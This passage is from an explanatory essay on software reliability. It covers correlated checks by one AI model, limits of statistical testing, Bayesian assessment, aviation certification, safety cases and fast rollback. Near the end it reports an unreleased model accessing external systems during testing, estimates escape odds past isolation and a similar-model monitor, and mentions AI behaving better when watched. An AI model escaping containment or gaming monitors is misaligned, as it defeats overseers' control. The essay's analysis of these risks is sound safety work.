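None of these experiments had a single model write the code and tests and then review the result. The closest evidence is probably the low gain from voting among one model's programs, which suggests that errors in the three steps would be strongly dependent.

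To see what that could do, suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 faults over a year. Of these, 900 are slips, such as a wrong variable name, and 100 are misreadings of the owner's rules, such as the shipping bug if the agent thought free shipping depended on the price before the discount. The same model usually repeats its misreadings when it writes tests and reviews code. The miss rates below are invented:

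| | Slips left | Misreadings left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After the model's tests, which miss 10% of slips and 95% of misreadings | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| After the model's review, which misses 30% and 90% | 27 | 86 | 113 |
| Then *either* a second review by the same model | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| *or* the owner's own examples, which miss 50% and 20% | 14 | 17 | 31 |

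The owner is worse than the model at finding slips, but her examples remove almost three quarters of the remaining faults, while the second AI review removes only a quarter. When the existing checks are all alike, a mediocre check with different weaknesses can remove more of the remaining faults than another good check of the same kind.

A canary is often different enough to help, because real customers and traffic create conditions the model didn't account for. It still wouldn't catch the shipping bug.

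### One failure in a billion hours

A shop can tolerate a few wrong totals, but some systems need failure rates so low that nobody can demonstrate them by running the software.

Littlewood and Strigini cite critical systems on civil aircraft, which should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10^9) hours. This requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

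Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so an assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must already have seen a billion. That takes about 114,000 years with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 1,000 copies running at once, provided nobody changes the software in the meantime. Using the zero-failure bound (3/n) to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one per billion hours requires three times as much running.

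Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix removes a rarer one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

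Redundancy looks more promising, but it depends on separately written programs failing independently, which is hard to show. If three such programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, suppose that joint failures really happen once in ten million hours, more than 300 times as often. A century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failures, so the testers would probably not discover that their estimate was badly wrong.

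Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can reveal dependence between fairly unreliable programs but can't establish independence for extremely reliable ones. Likewise, the planted faults in the two-gate example can show that review often misses what tests miss, but not that the chance of both missing a fault is one in a billion.

### Starting with some confidence

A clean test run is more convincing if there was already good reason to trust the software. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a judgement of how likely each possible failure rate is. Each correct result then shifts some probability from higher rates to lower ones.

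Few assessors can justify assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what she can defend about the software. The method then considers every prior that fits those statements and reports the worst result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

Suppose the shop owner wants to claim that fewer than one order in 10,000 gets a wrong total. Her only prior statement is that there is a probability θ that the checkout has no fault at all in its totals. In the worst case, all the remaining probability lies just above her limit, where a bad checkout is hardest to detect. After n random orders with correct totals, her confidence that the checkout meets the limit is therefore at least

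θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − 0.0001)^n).

| Prior confidence that the checkout is fault-free (θ) | Correct orders needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68,000 |
| 50% | 29,000 |
| 83% | 14,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

The 2% and 83% are the chances that code is correct after passing its tests, taken from the earlier examples of a hard task and an ordinary one. The shop could use its own figure if it audited a sample of its passing changes.

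What the owner states about the failure rate before testing has to be stronger than the claim it supports. Suppose she can say only that she is 83% confident the rate is within her limit. The worst prior then puts 83% of the probability exactly at the limit and 17% just above it. A run of correct orders is almost equally likely under both rates, so after a million of them she is still only 83% confident.

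So it matters where prior confidence comes from. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions evidence that the software may be fault-free, as well as "improvement arguments", which compare a new system with an older one. A formal proof could support the claim that software is fault-free, and so could the developer's record, though only weakly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and there is no other reason to trust it, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

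For a software shop's track record to count, the next project also has to resemble the earlier ones, and the researchers know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. If the shop switches its agent to a new model, it isn't clear how much of the old model's record still counts.

An assessor who is already 90% confident that an aircraft system is fault-free still needs about 750 million hours without a failure, or 85,000 years, to support the billion-hour claim.

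### What certifiers ask for

Running the software can't supply enough evidence that it's safe, so certifiers also look at how the developers built and checked it. DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, requires three things that a passing test suite doesn't provide.

- **Traceability.** Developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link the code back to a requirement. The memorised "compiler" from SpecBench would have trouble here, because no requirement calls for 2,900 lines of stored answers.
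- **Coverage.** For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the shop accepts a discount code only if it is valid, unexpired and unused. That takes at least four tests, one where all three conditions hold and three where exactly one fails. The owner would then have to test an expired code.
- **Independence.** For many of the most critical checks, the person who does the checking can't be the one who wrote the item. A fresh session of the same model may look like a separate checker, but if it shares the author's misconceptions, it defeats much of the purpose of the rule.

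These requirements make certain mistakes less likely, but they don't produce a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard as saying that methods for predicting reliability from measures of the development process "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, gives statistics a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends testing with random inputs, most strongly at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. It also lets developers argue that a component is "proven in use" if they have records of enough operation of the same version, under conditions like those it will meet next, and some assurance that users reported the failures. Microsoft's November outage,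 which followed months without problems, shows why the conditions need to be similar.

### How updates use up the evidence

Operating history is evidence about the version that was running. A repair usually improves software, but it can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. They think the only way to become confident that a fix hasn't made things worse is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

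Suppose the shop owner is 95% confident that her checkout meets its limit, and 95% confident that any given update leaves it no worse. Without new evidence, she can justify only about 90% confidence after one update and 57% after ten. She can justify more by showing that an update doesn't affect the code that calculates totals, which is easier if the programmers have kept that code separate.

Frequent releases make this much harder. If the shop releases twenty times a day, each version handles about 1,000 orders before the next replaces it. Even if all 1,000 are correct, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, thirty times her limit. The problem is harder still for an AI assistant, because a new model or a few changed words in its instructions may affect its replies on any subject.

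### Safety cases

Someone has to put all this evidence together and decide whether it is enough. In safety-critical industries, developers often do this in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case for the checkout might start with the claim that it will charge a wrong total on fewer than one order in 10,000 next month. That claim depends on several others:

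- The written rules say what the owner wants.
- The finished code gave correct totals for 30,000 fresh, random orders.
- Whatever judged those totals was right.
- Next month's orders will resemble the ones in the sample.
- The shop will release the same version that it tested.

The owner then has to give evidence for each claim. If the third claim rests on a program written by the same agent that wrote the checkout, a reader can see that the 30,000 orders are weaker evidence than they seem, which a list of passed tests wouldn't show.

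A safety case can also be a defence of a decision that someone has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. It helps to have someone else look for flaws in the argument, preferably someone who doesn't lose money if the release is late.

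In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs, which produce the most capable AI models. The month before, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

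A safety case for a training run has to rest largely on the isolation of the training environment, monitoring of the model's actions, and a commitment to stop under stated conditions. It can't rely on tests of the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet.

The two-gate formula applies here too. Suppose isolation fails against one escape attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one in ten. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. But the attempts that get past isolation will tend to be the cleverest, and if the monitor misses half of those, the figure rises to one in 200. If the monitor is a similar AI model, its blind spots may also resemble those of the model it watches.

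### When fast rollback is better than certification

Many software engineers would say that most of this is a waste of time for an online shop, and they have a good argument. The expected loss from a fault in a release is roughly

chance that the release has the fault × failures per hour × hours until rollback × loss per failure.

Certification reduces the chance that the code has a fault, and monitoring reduces the time it takes to notice one. Halving either halves the expected loss, and it often takes much less work to notice a fault sooner than to prove that there isn't one.

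The shop's figures support this. Checking 30,000 orders by hand to certify the owner's limit would take her 500 hours, at a minute each. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the shop gets two orders a day wrong and loses $10 a day if each error costs $5. Alternatively, she can check the 59 discounted canary orders from the earlier example. That takes an hour, will very probably reveal the shipping bug, and costs about $15 in undercharged orders. She could then check a few more orders each week for faults she missed.

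Certification also delays repairs. Littlewood and Strigini report that some space projects use old, slow computers partly because certification takes so long. A shop that had to certify every change might leave a known security hole open for weeks. Canary orders are also better evidence about current conditions than last year's orders, because they come from real customers.

This argument is convincing as long as each failure does little harm and the shop can correct it. A $5 undercharge meets both conditions, but a deleted photograph may not. The total harm must also stay small. A release that can delete every account in one night isn't safe just because its other failures do little harm on average. It also matters who is harmed, because a shop can refund its own customers but can't compensate a stranger whose address it leaked without knowing it.

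Someone also has to notice the fault soon. If nobody checks the totals, "hours until rollback" can run to months, and the calculation no longer favours monitoring. The rollback has to work, including for old changes, like the one behind Microsoft's outage, and for data the new version has already changed. An AI system must also not behave better when it detects monitoring.

Few large systems meet these conditions in every part, but a team can often isolate the parts that do. Knight and Leveson expected engineers to identify the functions that could do the most damage and protect those more heavily. The shop's assistant, for example, could send every refund through a small program that allows at most 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each. The owner can have that program tested at every boundary or proved correct, and then improve the assistant as often as she likes. If the program works and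 the assistant has no other way to move money, it can lose at most $1,000 a day in refunds.
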